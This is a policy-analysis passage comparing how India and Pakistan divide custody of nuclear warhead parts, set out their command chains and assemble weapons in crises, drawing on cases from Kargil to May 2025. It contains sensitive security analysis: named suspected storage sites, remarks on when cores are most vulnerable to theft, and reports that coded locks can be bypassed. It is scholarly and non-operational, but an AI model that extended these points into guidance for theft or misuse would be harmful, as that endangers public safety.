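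The dispute over India's fusion weapons best illustrates his point about accountability. The scientific leaders who oversaw the 1998 tests insisted that India could build reliable ones without testing again. P. K. Iyengar, a former chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, and A. N. Prasad, a former director of BARC, disagreed, and the armed forces had quietly raised doubts within a year of the tests. The organizations that made and kept the warheads were also the main source of information about whether they worked, so the prime minister had little way to check independently. Arun Singh had foreseen the difficulty years before. "The army will not take the scientists' word that it will work," he told Chengappa.

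The argument about effectiveness depends on distinguishing readiness, or how quickly a force can fire, from what Koithara calls operationalisation, the training, equipment and organization that people need to do their jobs in war. Greater readiness can increase the risk of accidents and misuse, but he thinks more operationalisation reduces it, because rehearsal prepares people for the unfamiliar work that a crisis forces on them. He expects even a tightly planned chain with three channels to become decentralized in the confusion of war. He also thinks a better rehearsed force could be smaller, because planners would not need extra warheads to make up for doubts about the ones they had.

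Kanwal's objections are more practical. Launch crews need to know where the warheads will come from, how to mount them and what to check, and they can learn this only by repeated drills with dummies. He also thought laboratories were poor places to store cores, because an enemy would target the laboratories first and a strike would kill many civilians nearby. He preferred sites in central and southern India, including army cantonments and airfields. More cores would probably survive a first strike there, but they would be on land that the armed forces control.

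Both men are former officers who would give the military a larger role, so their criticism calls for some caution. But Koithara's distinction shows that a government could meet much of his criticism without giving up divided custody, by having the three organizations rehearse together often with dummy cores while keeping the real ones apart. Saran said in his speech that India holds regular drills, but he gave no details that an outsider could check. White (2014), in *Command and Control of India's Nuclear Forces*, judged that the system had steadily matured and avoided many of the problems of India's conventional forces, though it was less robust than the American or Russian systems.

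Tellis argues for civilian custody in RAND's *India's Emerging Nuclear Posture*. He describes a "force-in-being" of unassembled warheads whose components are stored separately under strict civilian control. India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so it can accept a delay in retaliating if enough of its weapons survive an attack. Kanwal, despite his complaints, agreed that there was no compelling reason to keep complete warheads on their missiles in peacetime. He also thought it prudent to store the cores separately, to prevent accidents and use by a rogue officer.

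India's history of accidents with its delivery systems supports storing warheads apart from them. Ramana and Borja cite a database that lists 46 accidents since 1981 involving the Jaguar and nine since 1987 involving the Mirage 2000, both aircraft with a nuclear role. In 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which came down in Pakistan. Accidents like these cannot become nuclear accidents if the warheads are stored elsewhere, whether scientists or soldiers run the store.

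Civilian custody has to be justified by the protection it adds against insiders, and there is little evidence of how much it adds. There is no public record of an unauthorized attempt to use an Indian nuclear weapon, but the same is true of states where the military holds both the warheads and the delivery systems. The argument for civilian custody therefore rests on the way it divides control between organizations.

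Kanwal thought electronic locks could do this job better. If civilian leaders held the codes, they could entrust the weapons to the armed forces and, he argued, have more control than possession alone would give them. This would be a good reason to end civilian custody if India had such locks. Chengappa reported that Indian warheads had about half a dozen safety locks, but Kanwal could only assume that some required a code. Other safety locks prevent accidental explosions but do not stop a trained crew that wants to fire. Without firm evidence of coded locks, outsiders can't tell whether giving the military custody of the cores would also give it the ability to use them.

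### Custody in 2025 and 2026

Recent accounts give the SFC a larger role in storage than older ones do. The Diplomat's *The Evolution of India's Strategic Forces Command* (2025) describes it as responsible for handling, securing, storing and launching India's nuclear weapons. The African's *Unpacking India's Evolving Nuclear Strategy Amidst Regional Threats* (2026) likewise describes the SFC as managing the stockpile, under the Nuclear Command Authority. Neither article explains what happened to the DAE's custody of the cores. NTI reports that India keeps its warheads off their launchers and in separate storage facilities, but does not say who runs the facilities.

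Custody of the delivery systems is also divided. According to The Diplomat, the missiles belong to regular army missile units, so the SFC shares custody of them with the army. The air force was short of fighters and declined to hand any over permanently. It controls a set number of dual-role aircraft in normal times, and the SFC takes them over for nuclear missions. The air force could therefore delay a nuclear mission by holding on to the aircraft, but the SFC would still have the missiles.

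The SFC has also built its own storage sites and others that it shares with conventional forces. The Diplomat identifies a site at Morki in Rajasthan, about 300 kilometres from the Pakistani border, as a suspected missile base and possible warhead store. If warheads are there, they may be a short drive from their launchers. Satellite images can show bunkers and launch pads, but not whether a bunker contains warheads or whether DAE staff control access to it.

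Warheads at a missile base could still be in civilian hands, just as American bombs at European air bases remain in American hands. The scientists would need their own guards there, or soldiers willing to obey them. The likely sufficient groups depend on who holds the warhead and in what state:

| Arrangement | Smallest sufficient group | Who can stop use by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Core with the DAE, assembly with the DRDO | DAE, DRDO and a launch unit | Any of the three |
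| Complete warhead in a store that the scientists control | The scientists and a launch unit | Either |
| Complete warhead in an SFC store | SFC storage staff and a launch unit | Either, unless one commander can direct both |
| Warhead mounted on its missile | The launch crew, with a code if there is a coded lock | The crew, and any holder of the code |

India may have warheads in several of these arrangements at once. Koithara expected it to rely increasingly on integrated warheads without separable cores, so the DAE and DRDO would have to share custody of the whole warhead or give it up. Sealing missiles in canisters and sending submarines on patrol make custody even harder to divide. Oneindia's *In a First, India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads in Peacetime* reported that the dozen or so Indian warheads in SIPRI's deployed category were already on their delivery systems, though warheads can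 be in that category without being mounted.

Indian officials and officers told the political scientist Vipin Narang, for a 2013 article, that highly centralized procedural control still existed over the arsenal. Ramana and Borja quote this assurance without naming the people who gave it. Procedural control governs when a crew with a complete weapon may use it, whereas under the older division the crew would not have had a complete weapon until the scientists brought them the rest.

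## Dispersed parts under one organization: Pakistan

Pakistan may divide its warheads into more pieces than India does, but a single military headquarters, the Strategic Plans Division (SPD), appears to run all the storage sites. Samar Mubarakmand, a scientist who had directed the complex that develops Pakistan's missiles, said in 2013 that each warhead is kept in three or four parts, at three or four locations, until just before launch. In India's older arrangement, a civilian agency, a defence laboratory and the armed forces could each refuse to hand over a part. Keeping parts at separate sites can stop a thief or a rogue local commander, but it is a much weaker barrier to someone who can give orders at every site.

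### The Strategic Plans Division

Pakistan announced its nuclear command structure in February 2000, under the military government of General Pervez Musharraf. The National Command Authority (NCA) decides nuclear policy, including whether to use the weapons. The president chaired it at first, and the prime minister does so now. The US Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016) lists its other members as four ministers (foreign affairs, defence, interior and finance), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, the three service chiefs and the head of the Strategic Plans Division (SPD). Including the chair, that made five civilians and five military officers. A launch required consensus among them, with the chair casting the final vote, so it is unclear whether one minister's objection could stop an attack.

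The SPD is the NCA's secretariat, but it also does much more. *Pakistan's Strategic Thinking and the Role of Nuclear Weapons* (Durrani, 2004) describes its structure, based on interviews with officials there. Durrani, a retired Pakistani major general, listed directorates for operations and plans, weapons development, arms control, and command and communications systems, along with a security adviser who ran counterintelligence. An army general headed the division. Its officers, who came from all three services, drafted nuclear strategy, planned how the forces would move and fight, and worked out the chain of command, including any advance delegation of authority to use the weapons.

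*Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) quotes Feroz Khan, a former SPD director, who wrote in 2019 that the division also directs storage and controls all movements and deployments of nuclear forces. Mian reports that the SPD also manages the scientific organizations that enrich uranium, produce plutonium and develop the weapons. A Pakistani laboratory director who refused to release a core would therefore be defying his own headquarters, whereas the head of India's atomic energy department answers to the prime minister and has no military superior.

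The army, navy and air force each have a strategic force command for their nuclear missiles or aircraft. The services train and administer these commands, while the NCA keeps operational control and the SPD coordinates the plans. Khalid Kidwai, a former head of the SPD, said in 2015 that the services had only "day-to-day administrative control, some kind of technical control" over the weapons. Under that description, a service could still look after some of the warheads itself. If air force technicians maintain bombs in a bunker on their own base, the SPD can forbid them to move the bombs but can't physically stop them unless its own guards control the entrance.

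The SPD has many guards. According to Mian, a former official put the security division at 20,000 people in 2013 and expected it to reach 28,000 within a few years. An SPD official cited by the Congressional Research Service counted more than 25,000 in security and intelligence together. The American Atomic Energy Commission was represented at Site Baker by only 11 civilians. With its much larger force, the SPD is plainly able to withhold a part from an army unit that comes for it without permission, but it is less clear who could withhold a part from the SPD.

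### What outsiders know about storage

Mubarakmand's statement is the most specific public description of how Pakistan stores its warheads. He had worked closely on the programme and was in a position to know, but he spoke after leaving his post and didn't say how far apart the locations were. They could be bunkers in one garrison or bases in different provinces. Kristensen and colleagues caution that details about Pakistan's forces usually come from retired officials speaking for themselves, because the government publishes almost nothing.

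Other evidence supports part of his account. The US Defense Department judged in 2001 that Pakistan probably stored its weapons as components and could probably assemble them fairly quickly. The Congressional Research Service found no reports that Pakistan had mated warheads to delivery systems even during the high alerts of 2001 and 2002. SIPRI, on a page with figures from about 2014, says it is widely believed that Pakistan stores its warheads apart from their missiles and aircraft in peacetime, but that the SPD has never confirmed this. SIPRI's statement supports a weaker claim than Mubarakmand's.

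In May 2024 Kidwai, by then an adviser to the NCA, told an audience in Islamabad that Pakistan had no policy against using nuclear weapons first. He also spoke of its "operationally ready nuclear capability", which seemed to contradict Mubarakmand. Kidwai didn't say how soon a "ready" weapon could be used, so his statement is compatible with Mubarakmand's if trained crews can assemble a warhead quickly. Both statements serve Pakistan, which wants foreigners to believe that its weapons are hard to steal or misuse and wants India to believe that they will work at short notice.

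Mubarakmand's description is also more than a decade old, and Mian doubts whether Pakistan's newer cruise and battlefield missiles suit component storage as well as its large ballistic missiles do. Mian lists nine suspected storage sites, including depots beside the air bases at Sargodha and Masroor, but no public source shows which parts each site holds. On this evidence, Pakistan probably still keeps its warheads off their delivery systems in peacetime. It probably kept many of them disassembled in the 2000s, but it is uncertain whether it still does.

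### What personnel rules and codes add

Separation does not stop a lone technician from taking a core out of the vault where he works, and it offers no protection once a weapon is assembled. Rules about people and codes can cover both cases. Under a two-person rule, nobody may handle a weapon alone, so a technician who wanted to steal a core would have to deceive or recruit a colleague.

Durrani described a Pakistani variant in which three people each hold part of the code that arms a weapon. He identified only two of the holders in each of his examples: the base and unit commanders at an air base, and the group and unit commanders in the army. The Congressional Research Service later reported that at least two people, and perhaps three, had to authenticate launch codes.

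In both of Durrani's examples, one holder is probably the other's superior. The rule would work well against a plotting junior officer, because he couldn't arm the weapon without his commander. It would work less well against a commander who claimed to have received an order and told the junior officer to supply his part of the code. The junior officer could refuse, but he is trained to obey, and in a war he might have no way to check whether the order was real.

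Durrani also mentions an exception for aircraft with a single pilot, who receives the full code in flight. Until then, someone who stole the aircraft with its bomb could not arm the bomb. Once the pilot has the code, he can use the bomb alone, and the only way to stop him is a recall order, which he can choose to disobey.

As in South Africa, the code is a physical barrier only if it opens a lock. Former Pakistani officers say Pakistan has developed permissive action links without American help. In 2004 Durrani judged the Pakistani system less sophisticated than the American one, so the locks may have come later, or the officers may be using the term "permissive action links" loosely.

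Headquarters can still prevent use after sending a complete warhead to a base if the SPD or the NCA keeps part of the code. But if officers at the base have the whole code between them, they and the launch crew become a sufficient group as soon as the warhead arrives. In Durrani's examples, at least two parts of the code are at the base, and no public account establishes where the third is.

These rules depend on reliable people to follow them. Durrani reported that at least three intelligence or security agencies had to clear anyone who took up a sensitive job, after checking the person's family, education and political leanings. But he also observed that guards in Pakistan tended to relax or waive such checks for important individuals, out of respect for elders and people in authority. Those individuals are the people best placed to give an improper order.

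### Theft, insiders and the American debate

Such an individual caused the best known failure of Pakistani nuclear security. In February 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had run the country's main uranium enrichment laboratory, confessed on television to spreading nuclear weapons technology abroad. At that time the guards at a nuclear installation answered to its director, so Khan was in charge of the people who should have been watching him. Durrani wanted an independent security agency directly under the NCA, outside the command structure of both the laboratories and the armed forces. The large force that Pakistan later built belongs to the SPD, so laboratory directors can no longer give the guards orders, but the head of the SPD can.

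Other insiders caused alarm in the same years. Two retired scientists from the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan in August 2001 and discussed how to build nuclear weapons. Musharraf said in 2004 that junior members of the army and air force had taken part in an attempt to assassinate him. None of these people is known to have had access to a warhead or a core, but their cases show why American officials doubted Pakistan's screening.

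With separate storage, a thief who breaks into one site doesn't get a complete weapon, but the Congressional Research Service notes that a core may be easier to remove when it is not inside a weapon. Kristensen and colleagues assume that the core of an early Pakistani warhead contains 15 to 18 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so a vehicle could carry a core, and the core could supply most of what a terrorist group lacks to build a weapon.

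Storing cores at more sites also creates more places to steal them from. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a core being stolen from any one vault is 1 per cent a year. If the risks are independent, moving Pakistan's cores from one vault to six would raise the yearly chance of at least one theft from 1 per cent to about 6 per cent (1 − 0.99⁶). Dispersal therefore makes bomb material easier to steal, even though it makes stealing a working bomb harder.

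American officials have mostly expressed confidence in Pakistan's security measures, while admitting that they can see little of them. Admiral Michael Mullen, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2008 that the weapons were secure to the best of his understanding, but told senators the next year that American knowledge was limited. Gary Samore, a White House official, praised Pakistan's programmes in 2011 but worried that even good ones might break down in a country under such political strain. In 2016 Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, was particularly concerned about battlefield weapons, which she thought Pakistan could not make as secure once it had deployed them. In October 2022 President Biden called Pakistan "one of the most dangerous nations in the world" and said its nuclear controls lacked cohesion.

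Pakistan quickly and forcefully rejected Biden's remark, as it had rejected earlier criticism. Musharraf had claimed in 2007 that the weapons were under "total custodial controls", and later officials pointed to the SPD's guards, training centre and intelligence staff. Pakistan accepted American training and some equipment but refused access to its weapons sites. An SPD officer called such access a red line. The United States therefore couldn't check most of what it was told. American concern may have eased since then. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the 2025 assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency mentions Pakistan's battlefield weapons but doesn't warn about the arsenal's security.

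Pakistan also has reason to hide its weapons from foreign governments, not only from thieves. Journalists have reported that the Pentagon drew up plans to remove Pakistan's weapons if the government lost control of them, although Robert Gates, then defense secretary, denied in 2010 that the United States intended to take them over. After the attacks of September 2001, when Musharraf was unsure whether the United States might strike his nuclear sites, he reportedly had the arsenal moved to at least six secret new locations. Dispersing weapons this way protects them from foreign attack or seizure, and it is not evidence that Pakistan's leaders meant to divide control among themselves.

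### Many sites and few institutions

Musharraf's order suggests that dispersal does little to restrain the person at the top. He was both president and army chief in 2001. If he could order every part moved to a new site, he could presumably also have ordered the parts brought together.

The sufficient groups for a Pakistani weapon depend on whether we count sites or institutions. Suppose a warhead is stored in four parts at four sites. Using it requires the staff of all four sites and a launch unit, and any of these five groups can prevent its use by refusing. If we count institutions instead, use requires only the SPD, which directs the four sites, and the strategic force command that has the launcher. If one officer commands both, he can order everything needed for use, and the only remaining check is that his subordinates might disobey.

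| Who attempts improper use | What he can already direct | What he still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Commander of one storage site | One part of the warhead | The other sites and a launch unit |
| Commander of a missile unit | A launcher and its crew | All parts of the warhead |
| Head of the SPD | All the storage sites | A launch unit |
| An officer above both the SPD and the missile forces | All the sites and the launchers | Obedience from subordinates |

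The table assumes that the SPD actually has custody of every part. If a service instead holds complete warheads at its own base, the commander there needs much less help.

Disobedience is a real safeguard, but adding sites does little to strengthen it. If each of four site commanders would independently join an improper attempt one time in a hundred, all four would join one time in a hundred million. Suppose instead that their common superior gives an improper order one time in a hundred, and each commander has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. All four would obey such an order about 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴), so improper assembly would happen about once in 150 times. With eight sites, it would happen about once in 230. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a state that fears its own senior officers gains more from one custodian outside their chain of command than from several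 more sites within it.

Dispersal is more useful if the organization splits. Michael Krepon, an American analyst, argued that prolonged infighting between Pakistan's president, prime minister and army chief could endanger the army's unity of command, which he considered essential for nuclear security. A faction that seized one storage site during such a conflict would have only some of the parts. Unlike India's older arrangement, which relied on custodians being independent of each other, Pakistan's depends on the army staying united, and dispersal offers partial protection if it doesn't.

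### What the 27th Amendment changed

Until November 2025, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee ranked above both the SPD and the strategic forces. In Durrani's account, the SPD worked directly under the president, the prime minister and the chairman, who also gave overall military direction to the services' strategic commands. The president appointed the chairman on the prime minister's advice, and the law had allowed even an air chief to take the post, according to The News' *Asim Munir to be COAS for another 5 years*. The chairman could therefore be someone who did not owe his position to the army chief.

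Pakistan's *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (Gazette of Pakistan, 2025) abolished the chairman's post from 27 November 2025. It makes the army chief Chief of the Defence Forces as well, and it creates a Commander of the National Strategic Command. The prime minister appoints the Commander from the army on the army chief's recommendation. The prime minister can presumably reject a name, but the text gives him no way to choose an officer the army chief has not recommended.

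The amendment also protects the present army chief, Asim Munir, because he is a field marshal. A field marshal keeps his rank and uniform for life and has the same immunity from criminal proceedings as the president. Parliament can remove him only by the procedure for impeaching a president, which requires a two-thirds majority. A prime minister would therefore find it very hard to replace Munir over a disagreement about the Commander.

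The National Assembly of Pakistan's *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) sets out the terms of the post but doesn't mention nuclear weapons or the NCA, so it doesn't establish what the new Commander controls. The Commander serves for three years, and the prime minister can reappoint him or extend his term on the army chief's recommendation. Nobody can challenge these decisions in court. The Express Tribune reports that the ordinary army rules on retirement and removal don't apply to him. This may give him some independence during his term, because the army chief can't dismiss him under those rules, but he needs the army chief's support for a second term.

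The post stayed empty for almost eight months, until Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif appointed General Syed Aamer Raza, previously the army's chief of general staff, on 24 July 2026. According to The Quint's *General Aamer Raza's Appointment Signals a New Military Order in Pakistan* (2026), the new headquarters brings the army, navy and air force strategic commands under one command structure. Banerji (2026), in *Pakistan Names New Nuclear Command Chief*, expects the heads of the SPD and the Army Strategic Force Command to report to Raza too. If both are right, he is in the position described in the last row of the table. Both accounts come from Indian outlets, and Banerji used to run the Pakistan desk at India's foreign intelligence agency, so the reporting lines need confirmation from Pakistan.

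The NCA's membership is changing in the same direction. The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026), a bill that the assembly has passed, would replace the chairman with the army chief throughout the law that governs the NCA. It would also add the Commander as a member and remove one existing entry, presumably the army chief's old seat. The number of officers would then stay the same, but the army chief would sit with a Commander he had recommended instead of a chairman he had not chosen.

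The main argument for the new post is efficiency. The Media Line's *Pakistan Elevates General To Lead New Nuclear Command* describes the aims as simpler command, better preparedness and a more credible deterrent, and The Quint adds that Pakistan wanted closer cooperation between the services, particularly after its conflict with India in May 2025. Supporters can also point out that the NCA, under the prime minister, keeps the final say over use. These arguments are reasonable if the main danger is that Pakistan's forces will respond too slowly or in confusion. Koithara criticized India's three-channel system on similar grounds. A single commander can bring the parts together with fewer requests and fewer chances for someone to hesitate, which also makes him more dangerous if he acts without permission.

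Critics see the change as part of a wider transfer of power to the army. JURIST's *Pakistan dispatch* (2025) argues that the amendment formalizes a dominance the military already had in practice. Nukta's *Pakistan's Senate takes up revised 27th Amendment after National Assembly approval* reports that one opposition party voted against the bill and another boycotted the proceedings. Much of the bill was about the courts, so neither action is evidence of a specific objection to the nuclear provisions. Banerji thinks that Raza's loyalty to Munir helped him get the job. Zee News' *After Asim Munir, who is Gen Syed Aamer Raza?* notes that he was eighth on the seniority list and had never served in the SPD or the Army Strategic Force Command. His background could make him more dependent on Munir or on the SPD's experienced staff.

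JURIST's point about existing practice also applies to custody. An army general already headed the SPD, and the army already had the ballistic missiles, so the amendment did not take a part of the weapon away from an independent custodian. But Pakistan lost a senior officer above both organizations whom the army chief had not selected. The people who keep an army missile's warhead, the crew that launches the missile and the Commander above them may now all depend on the army chief for their careers. A bomb carried by an aircraft still needs an air force crew, and the president appoints the air chief on the prime minister's advice, without a recommendation from the army.

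## Assembling separated weapons in a crisis

A state that stores its weapons in parts has to assemble them before it can use them, probably while a crisis is getting worse. Each step takes time, and several involve taking a part out of a guarded store. Each step may also end someone's chance to refuse, because a custodian who has handed over a core can no longer withhold it.

### India's four stages

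India reportedly prepares its weapons for use in four stages.

| Stage | What happens | What still prevents use |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Scientists fit the cores into the non-nuclear assemblies | The warheads have no delivery systems |
| Dispersal | Warheads and launchers move to scattered sites, where they are harder to destroy | Warheads and launchers are still apart |
| Mating | Technicians mount the warheads on missiles or aircraft | The military has no authority to fire, and may lack a code |
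| Release | Political leaders give the military authority to fire | Only the discipline of the people in the military chain |

Under India's older division of custody, the atomic energy department and the defence laboratories can halt the first stage by refusing to hand over their parts. They may be able to halt the next two by withdrawing the staff who look after the warheads. Their role ends after mating, because the armed forces then have complete weapons and no longer need the scientists.

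The two agencies therefore have to decide whether to refuse before they know how the government will use the weapons. Leaders who ask for the cores early in a crisis can truthfully call it a precaution, and an agency director would have little reason to defy them. If a week later they order an attack that he considers indefensible, he no longer has the cores. His veto is useful against plotters, who would request the cores without the prime minister's approval, but much weaker against a government that assembles its weapons openly and decides later how to use them.

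India's four-stage sequence reportedly once had six steps. It is unclear which ones the planners dropped or merged. A shorter sequence has fewer handovers that can go wrong, but it also gives leaders fewer points at which to pause. For some weapons, most of the sequence may now take place before a crisis begins. South Asian Voices (2026), an online policy magazine, reports that sealing missiles in canisters shortens launch time from hours to minutes. If a canister already has a warhead in it, only dispersal and release remain. CISS (2026), a Pakistani think tank, counts the Agni-V as India's only land-based canister missile, so the four stages may still apply to most of the land-based force.

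All this comes from unofficial accounts. Ramana and Borja (Institute for Security and Technology, 2020) quote Narang's judgement that the secrecy around India's nuclear posture is "extraordinary" and that only a handful of civilians, scientists and officers know the details.

### A three-day plan and a week of assembly

In the mid-1990s Indian planners reportedly assumed that the country could absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate within about 72 hours. In the spring of 1999 Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain heights near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir, and India fought until late July to remove them. During that war, weapon assembly alone reportedly took India about a week.

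The plan allowed 72 hours for the entire retaliation, less than half the week that staff needed in 1999. In that time, the survivors would have had to find out who was still in command, then assemble, move, mount and launch the weapons. The staff in 1999 also had working roads and telephones, and their laboratories had not been attacked.

*China–India Nuclear Rivalry in the "Second Nuclear Age"* (Kampani, 2014) offers a likely explanation. India had nuclear weapons by 1995 or 1996 but did not develop the routines for using them until 1999. The 72-hour figure was therefore an estimate for a procedure that few people, if any, had practised. In December 2001, India's defence minister, George Fernandes, was still confident that the country could "take a strike, survive, and then hit back". But Kampani reports a concern within Strategic Forces Command, whose officers would have had to carry out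 the retaliation, that it might find credible retaliation hard or even impossible after a nuclear strike, because its capabilities were not ready for immediate use and its command was spread among several bodies.

As Tellis argued, India does not need to retaliate quickly if enough of its weapons survive. An attacker who expects to lose several cities gains little if he loses them next week instead of tomorrow. Delay matters mainly because India might then not retaliate at all. A week gives the attacker time to find and bomb the surviving stores, and gives other governments time to press India to hold back.

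One slow assembly 27 years ago is weak evidence of what India can do now. Its forces have since held drills, and some of its newer warheads may not need assembly. India's current assembly time is not public.

### Disputed Pakistani preparations in 1999

American officials believed that Pakistan was also preparing its weapons during the Kargil war. The main witness is Bruce Riedel, who worked on President Clinton's National Security Council. In the Mail & Guardian he recalled that on 3 July 1999 there was "disturbing evidence" that Pakistan was preparing its arsenal for possible deployment. In a later account, reported by NDTV, he said that the CIA's secret daily brief of 4 July described preparations for "deployment and possible use", and he called the intelligence very compelling.

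Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's army chief, denied that his country had moved any nuclear assets, and India denied moving its own. Some Pakistani newspapers reported that the United States had invented the threat to make Pakistan withdraw from Kargil. According to Dawn, Riedel rejected this and said the Americans were genuinely worried. Sood (2026) suggests in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* that the intelligence may have been satellite images of activity at a missile test range and at the Sargodha air base.

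If so, the Americans may have seen launchers or aircraft and had to guess about the warheads. Riedel could have been honestly reporting a mistaken assessment. At most, one can reasonably conclude that Pakistan probably did something with its nuclear forces that was visible from outside. There is no public evidence that it fitted a core or mounted a warhead. India's denial is hard to reconcile with the reported week of assembly, unless the work didn't involve moving anything the government counted as a nuclear asset.

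Clinton raised the preparations when he met Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, in Washington on 4 July. A participant's account in Khaleej Times describes Sharif as surprised at how far his military had gone in preparing nuclear-armed missiles. If this is right, the army could begin preparing weapons without the head of government's knowledge. Storing the parts separately gave Sharif no control over them, because the army did not need his cooperation. Pakistan set up its National Command Authority the following year, after Musharraf had overthrown Sharif.

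### The long mobilization of 2001 and 2002

Gunmen from groups based in Pakistan attacked India's parliament on 13 December 2001. India responded by moving its army to the border, Pakistan did the same, and close to a million soldiers faced each other. The crisis eased only in June 2002.

India tested an Agni missile on 25 January, and Pakistan carried out four ballistic missile tests between 21 and 28 May. Sood, a former Indian diplomat, writes that the two countries notified each other in advance. He reads the tests as a message to the public at home and the notifications as a sign of restraint towards the opponent. Such tests show that a missile works, but not whether any warheads have been taken out of storage.

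In describing the crisis, Sood mentions no movement of warheads by either country, which is consistent with the lack of reports that Pakistan had mated any to delivery systems. Musharraf's reported dispersal of the arsenal after the September attacks was a precaution against the United States, so it is not evidence of preparation against India.

The conventional mobilization is a better documented case of slow preparation. Indian reserve formations took more than a month to reach their positions. By then Pakistan had deployed its own forces, Musharraf had publicly condemned the attack, and the American secretary of state was on his way. The delay helped prevent a war, but Indian planners saw it as a failure. A later idea, known as Cold Start, was to send smaller units across the border within days. Indian officials said they had not adopted it, but the talk gave Pakistan a justification for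 short-range nuclear missiles to use against such an attack. Similarly, a government that feels it missed an opportunity because its nuclear weapons took too long to assemble may look for weapons that don't need assembling.

### How assembly can make a crisis worse

A core is more vulnerable on a truck, where it has only an escort, than in a vault with thick walls and a permanent guard. Enlarging the escort makes it harder to overpower but easier to notice. Thieves who could never break into the vault might manage to stop the truck, particularly if a staff member tells them the route. An enemy who can't destroy a tunnel can still bomb the road outside it. Assembly also brings the parts to a few meeting points, where a thief no longer needs to find the missing piece once they have all arrived.

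An opponent may also mistake assembly for preparation to attack, because the first three stages look the same whether a government plans to fire or only fears attack. Narang argued in South Asian Voices that Indian leaders who saw Pakistan moving batteries of battlefield nuclear missiles towards the fighting would have to assume that Pakistan meant to use them, even if it was far from doing so. A retired commander of India's nuclear forces told Kampani that India's best response to undeniable evidence of an imminent nuclear attack would be a conventional precision strike. So if Pakistan moved its weapons to protect them, it could prompt India to attack them.

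India and Pakistan came close to this kind of misreading in February 2019, after Indian aircraft bombed a militant camp at Balakot and Pakistan captured an Indian pilot. Pakistan's foreign secretary told three Western ambassadors that an Indian missile unit had moved closer to the border. Sood objects that the shortest-range version of India's Prithvi missile had carried only conventional warheads since 2013. Pakistan would have found it hard to confirm this by looking at the launchers. Indian officials told the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, that Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack, while Pakistan's army chief told the Americans that India had moved first. Pompeo wrote that it took a few hours to convince each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. He may have exaggerated, as Sood suspects, and officials on both sides had reasons to alarm the Americans, but neither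 government seems to have been able to reassure itself without help.

Leaders may also assemble weapons too early because they fear finishing too late. Suppose assembly takes seven days and a government expects an attack in about ten. It can wait three days at most, and if the attack comes four days earlier than expected, assembly won't finish in time even if it starts today. The slower the procedure, the earlier a cautious government has to begin, when it knows less about what its opponent intends, and the more of the crisis the weapons spend assembled.

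Other safeguards may weaken at the same time. South Asian Voices summarizes a chapter in which Arceneaux and Feaver classify Pakistan's system as conditional, meaning that headquarters has firm control in peacetime but passes the ability to use weapons down the chain of command early in a crisis. According to the chapter, technical teams at Pakistani bases can bypass the coded lock on a warhead during a crisis. If so, a code held elsewhere may not prevent use once warheads and delivery systems have been joined. Arceneaux and Feaver also expect early delegation to make de-escalation harder, because political leaders would have to recover control from many officers at once.

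### Whether the delay gives diplomats time

Supporters of separate storage reply that slow assembly gives everyone time to stop. A leader who decides in anger to use the weapons has to wait days until they are ready, and foreign governments that notice the work can intervene before it ends. This is roughly what happened in July 1999, if the American intelligence was right. The United States noticed Pakistan's preparations while they were still under way, and Clinton used them to press Sharif to withdraw. Sharif agreed, though Pakistan was also losing the battle and risked losing international loans.

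This argument depends on someone noticing the preparations and interpreting them correctly. Sood argues that Pakistan uses nuclear gestures partly to draw in outside powers, because it wants the United States to urge restraint on India and wants China to give Pakistan political support. A government that wants mediators has a reason to let satellites see its launchers, which a government planning an attack would want to hide. Diplomats may therefore notice many bluffs and miss the most dangerous preparations.

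Diplomacy also takes time, which a short crisis may not allow. Diplomats had weeks at Kargil and months in 2002, but the most dangerous part of the 2019 crisis lasted about two days. If fighting moves much faster than assembly, slow assembly mainly affects whether the weapons are ready when the fighting starts, and leaders who worry that they won't be ready can begin assembling them in secret beforehand.

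### The conflict of May 2025

Gunmen killed 26 civilians near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan and on 7 May attacked nine sites that it said belonged to terrorist groups. Both sides increased their drone and missile attacks over the next three nights. On the morning of 10 May, India struck nine Pakistani airfields and three air-defence units with cruise missiles and precision-guided bombs. A ceasefire began at five that afternoon.

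The fighting lasted about three and a half days, half the time India reportedly needed to assemble its weapons in 1999. A country that took that long would have had no usable weapon during the conflict unless it had started assembly before the first strike. However, 15 days passed between the killings and India's attack, enough to finish assembly with a week to spare.

India's conventional weapons hit Pakistani air and missile bases that SIPRI describes as "assessed to have nuclear missions", according to Rana (2026), in *India may be mating nuclear warheads with launchers in peacetime*. Kristensen and colleagues identify some of the damage from repair contracts that Pakistan later advertised. The damaged bases include Masroor and Sargodha, which Mian had earlier named among suspected storage areas. The repair work at Sargodha included the runway, which F-16 aircraft use.

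A damaged runway is enough to disable part of a separated force. Bombs in a nearby bunker might be untouched, but aircraft can't deliver them until engineers fill the craters or crews take the bombs by road to another airfield. An Indian strike on a runway could therefore weaken Pakistan's ability to use nuclear weapons, even if it hit no warheads and India didn't intend that effect. Pakistani commanders would have to guess whether the strike was part of the conventional fighting or the start of an effort to disarm them.

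The uncertainty was greatest at the Kirana Hills, beside Sargodha, where tunnels may lead to underground rooms for handling weapons and missiles. Local people filmed what appeared to be at least one explosion there, but there was no sign of damage to buildings or tunnels. An Indian air marshal said the air force had not targeted the site and did not know what was in it. Kristensen and colleagues think the explosion may have been unintentional, because both governments played it down.

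Pakistan's political signals were also unclear. Its prime minister reportedly called a meeting of the National Command Authority on 10 May. The defence minister first described nuclear use as a very distant possibility, then said the meeting had never taken place. Sood considers this the only apparent nuclear gesture by either side, and India made no nuclear threats.

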